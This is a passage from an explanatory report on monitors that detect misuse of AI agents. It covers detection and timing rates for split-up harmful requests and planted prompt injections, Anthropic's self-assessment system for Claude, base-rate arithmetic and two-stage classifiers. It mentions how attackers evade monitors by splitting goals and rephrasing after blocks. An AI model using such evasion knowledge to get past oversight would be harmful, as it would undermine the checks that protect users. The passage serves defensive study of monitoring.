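| Quotations from the history; the agent | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |
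| User messages and tool results; the goal | 94.4% | 13.6% | – | – |
| The same plus the agent's messages; its latest action | 93.7% | 34.2% | 73.2% | 62.2% |

A dash means no threshold met the limit on false alarms. The lowest false alarm rates these two monitors could reach on planted instructions were 63% and 86%.

On split-up requests, the monitor that caught the most conversations had almost the worst timing. When Pramod and colleagues allowed for its tendency to react to the user's request one message early, it did about as well as the monitor that judges actions from the full history. Counting alarms up to four messages before the window as timely raised the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points and left their ranking unchanged. Much of the poor timing therefore came from alarms that were only a few messages early, and how serious that is depends on how strictly one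 defines the window.

The best monitor raised an alarm within the much shorter window for planted instructions in almost 95% of cases. A single tool result delivers the whole instruction, and the agent either follows it or doesn't. A user who splits up a goal takes many partly suspicious steps, and any of them can set off an alarm.

The two columns for each threat may also describe different settings of the same monitor, because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each column, taking whichever gave the best result within the limit. A more sensitive threshold catches more conversations, but the first alarm also comes earlier, often before the window. An operator has to pick one threshold, so they can't count on getting both figures. Pramod and colleagues also used the test conversations to choose the thresholds. When thresholds were chosen on separate data, results fell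 by an average of 12 points. A drop of that size would reduce the best result on split-up requests from 49.5% to under 38%.

A monitor that flags at most 10% of ordinary benign conversations can still exceed that rate for some groups of users. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. These copies start the same way as the harmful conversations, so they are much harder to classify than average benign traffic, and the average rate is a poor guide to how often monitors flag them.

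### Self-assessment on live traffic

All the results so far in this section come from simulated or staged conversations. Anthropic's self-assessment system, as Zhang and colleagues call it, has run on real conversations since June 2026. Claude assesses each conversation after replying. A program adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

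The method adds little computation because it reuses the stored results of processing the conversation instead of processing it again. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the structured part of an assessment takes about ten tokens, and the whole system adds less than 2% to the computation. A separate safety model that reprocesses the whole conversation can take up nearly a quarter of the computation.

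Anthropic used two stages to train Claude to detect harmful intent, much as Guo and colleagues did with TrajSafe. Claude first learned to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was given the full safety rules. This stage trained Claude only on the text of the assessments, so that it would not learn to write like the harmful users in the examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for a correct format, correct labels and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

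For Claude Fable 5, agreement with a stronger classifier was 78% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 94% for high-priority conversations. 凤凰网 reports that performance improved with model size, from about 16% to 96% across four sizes at the same false-positive rate. The 96% is higher than the result for Fable 5, so the two tests probably used different conversations.

### Agreement is not accuracy

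The 78% measures how often self-assessment agrees with another classifier's alarms, which can differ greatly from the share of harmful conversations it catches. Suppose a million conversations include 100 malicious ones. The stronger classifier correctly flags 90 of them and mistakenly flags 1,000 benign ones, a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. If self-assessment agrees with 78% of these 1,090 alarms, it flags about 850 of the conversations and leaves out about 240. Those 240 could include anywhere from none to all of the 90 malicious conversations, so a monitor with 78% agreement could catch nearly all of the harmful conversations or almost none.

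Neither extreme is likely. Blatant cases are easy for both models, and the higher agreement on high-priority conversations suggests that the ones self-assessment misses are mostly doubtful. But measuring agreement with the stronger classifier can't reveal the ten malicious conversations that classifier missed. If self-assessment flagged one of them, the comparison would count it as a false positive.

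Imitation makes this problem worse. Claude learned from a stronger model's assessments, so it tends to overlook what that model overlooks, as 凤凰网 also notes. If the same model supplied the reference labels for the test, the 78% would largely measure how well Claude had copied it. To measure accuracy, human reviewers would have to label a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither model flagged. This is expensive, because if one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 to find each one.

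One experiment suggests that Claude learned more than its teacher's labels. Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on the missing type. The catch rate hardly fell, and for fraud it ranged from 80% to above 90%. A general model presumably knows what fraud is before it is trained as a monitor. The performance of TurnGate, which has 4 billion parameters, fell much more when it was tested on a new subject, but the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute this to size alone.

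### What the rates mean at one in 10,000

The first example of a million conversations assumed that one in 1,000 was harmful. At one in 10,000, they would include 100 malicious and 999,900 benign ones, and the published rates, taken at face value, would give:

- true alarms: 0.78 × 100 = 78
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are correct: 78 / (78 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

About one alarm in 129 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only 78 of the 999,900 benign conversations, or about one in 12,800. Even if the monitor caught all 100 malicious conversations, 99% of its alarms would be false unless it also flagged fewer benign ones.

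The false alarm rates of TurnGate and TrajSafe can't be used directly in the same calculation, because they were measured on benign conversations that resemble harmful ones, and most real traffic doesn't. Suppose 1% of a million benign conversations are as difficult as TurnGate's hard negatives, and TurnGate wrongly blocks 16.6% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would then block 1,660 difficult and 990 ordinary conversations by mistake, while stopping 82 malicious ones. These proportions are invented, but the example shows that operators need to know how much of their benign traffic is difficult. Ordinary traffic may also cause more than a few false alarms, since TrajSafe intervened on exam questions.

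### Living with false alarms

A second, more careful check can remove most false alarms before they affect anyone. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* use this design. A light classifier handles the vast majority of conversations and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger classifier, instead of refusing them as an earlier system might have. Since few conversations reach the second stage, the operator can use a larger model there. Anthropic has also developed probes, small classifiers that take the assistant's internal activations as input and so reuse computation already done.

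If the second stage confirms 90% of the 78 true alarms and only 1% of the 9,999 false ones, about 70 true and 100 false alarms remain, so about 41% of the remaining alarms are correct. The 1% is optimistic because the false alarms come from the benign conversations that look most harmful, and a classifier will make more mistakes on these than on ordinary traffic. If it confirmed 10% of the false alarms, about 1,000 would remain alongside the 70 true ones.

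Anthropic also reduces the problem by grouping flags by organisation each night and sending accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. For example, if errors were independent, an innocent account with 20 conversations a day and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each would have about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more flags in a day. An account with five malicious conversations that day, each with a 78% chance of detection, would reach three flags about 93% of the time. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a company that tests other firms' security could trigger the monitor all day with legitimate work. For such customers, Anthropic can list the authorised targets in the instruction, so that Claude does not flag work on those targets but still flags attacks on others.

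Self-assessment is much weaker at blocking attacks in real time. When Anthropic tested this, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, as 凤凰网 reports. Attackers who are blocked know to rephrase and try again, as the simulated adversary did with TurnGate. Flags that the user never sees avoid this problem, but the first harmful reply has already reached the user by the time anyone reads the flag.

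The confirmed cases are better evidence that self-assessment finds real misuse than the agreement rate is. Zhang and colleagues write that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one investigation, it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led to a group that was using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams. Cases on this scale produce thousands of flags, so a monitor could find them even if its catch rate were far below 78%. They are weak evidence of how likely it is to catch someone who has one harmful conversation and never returns.
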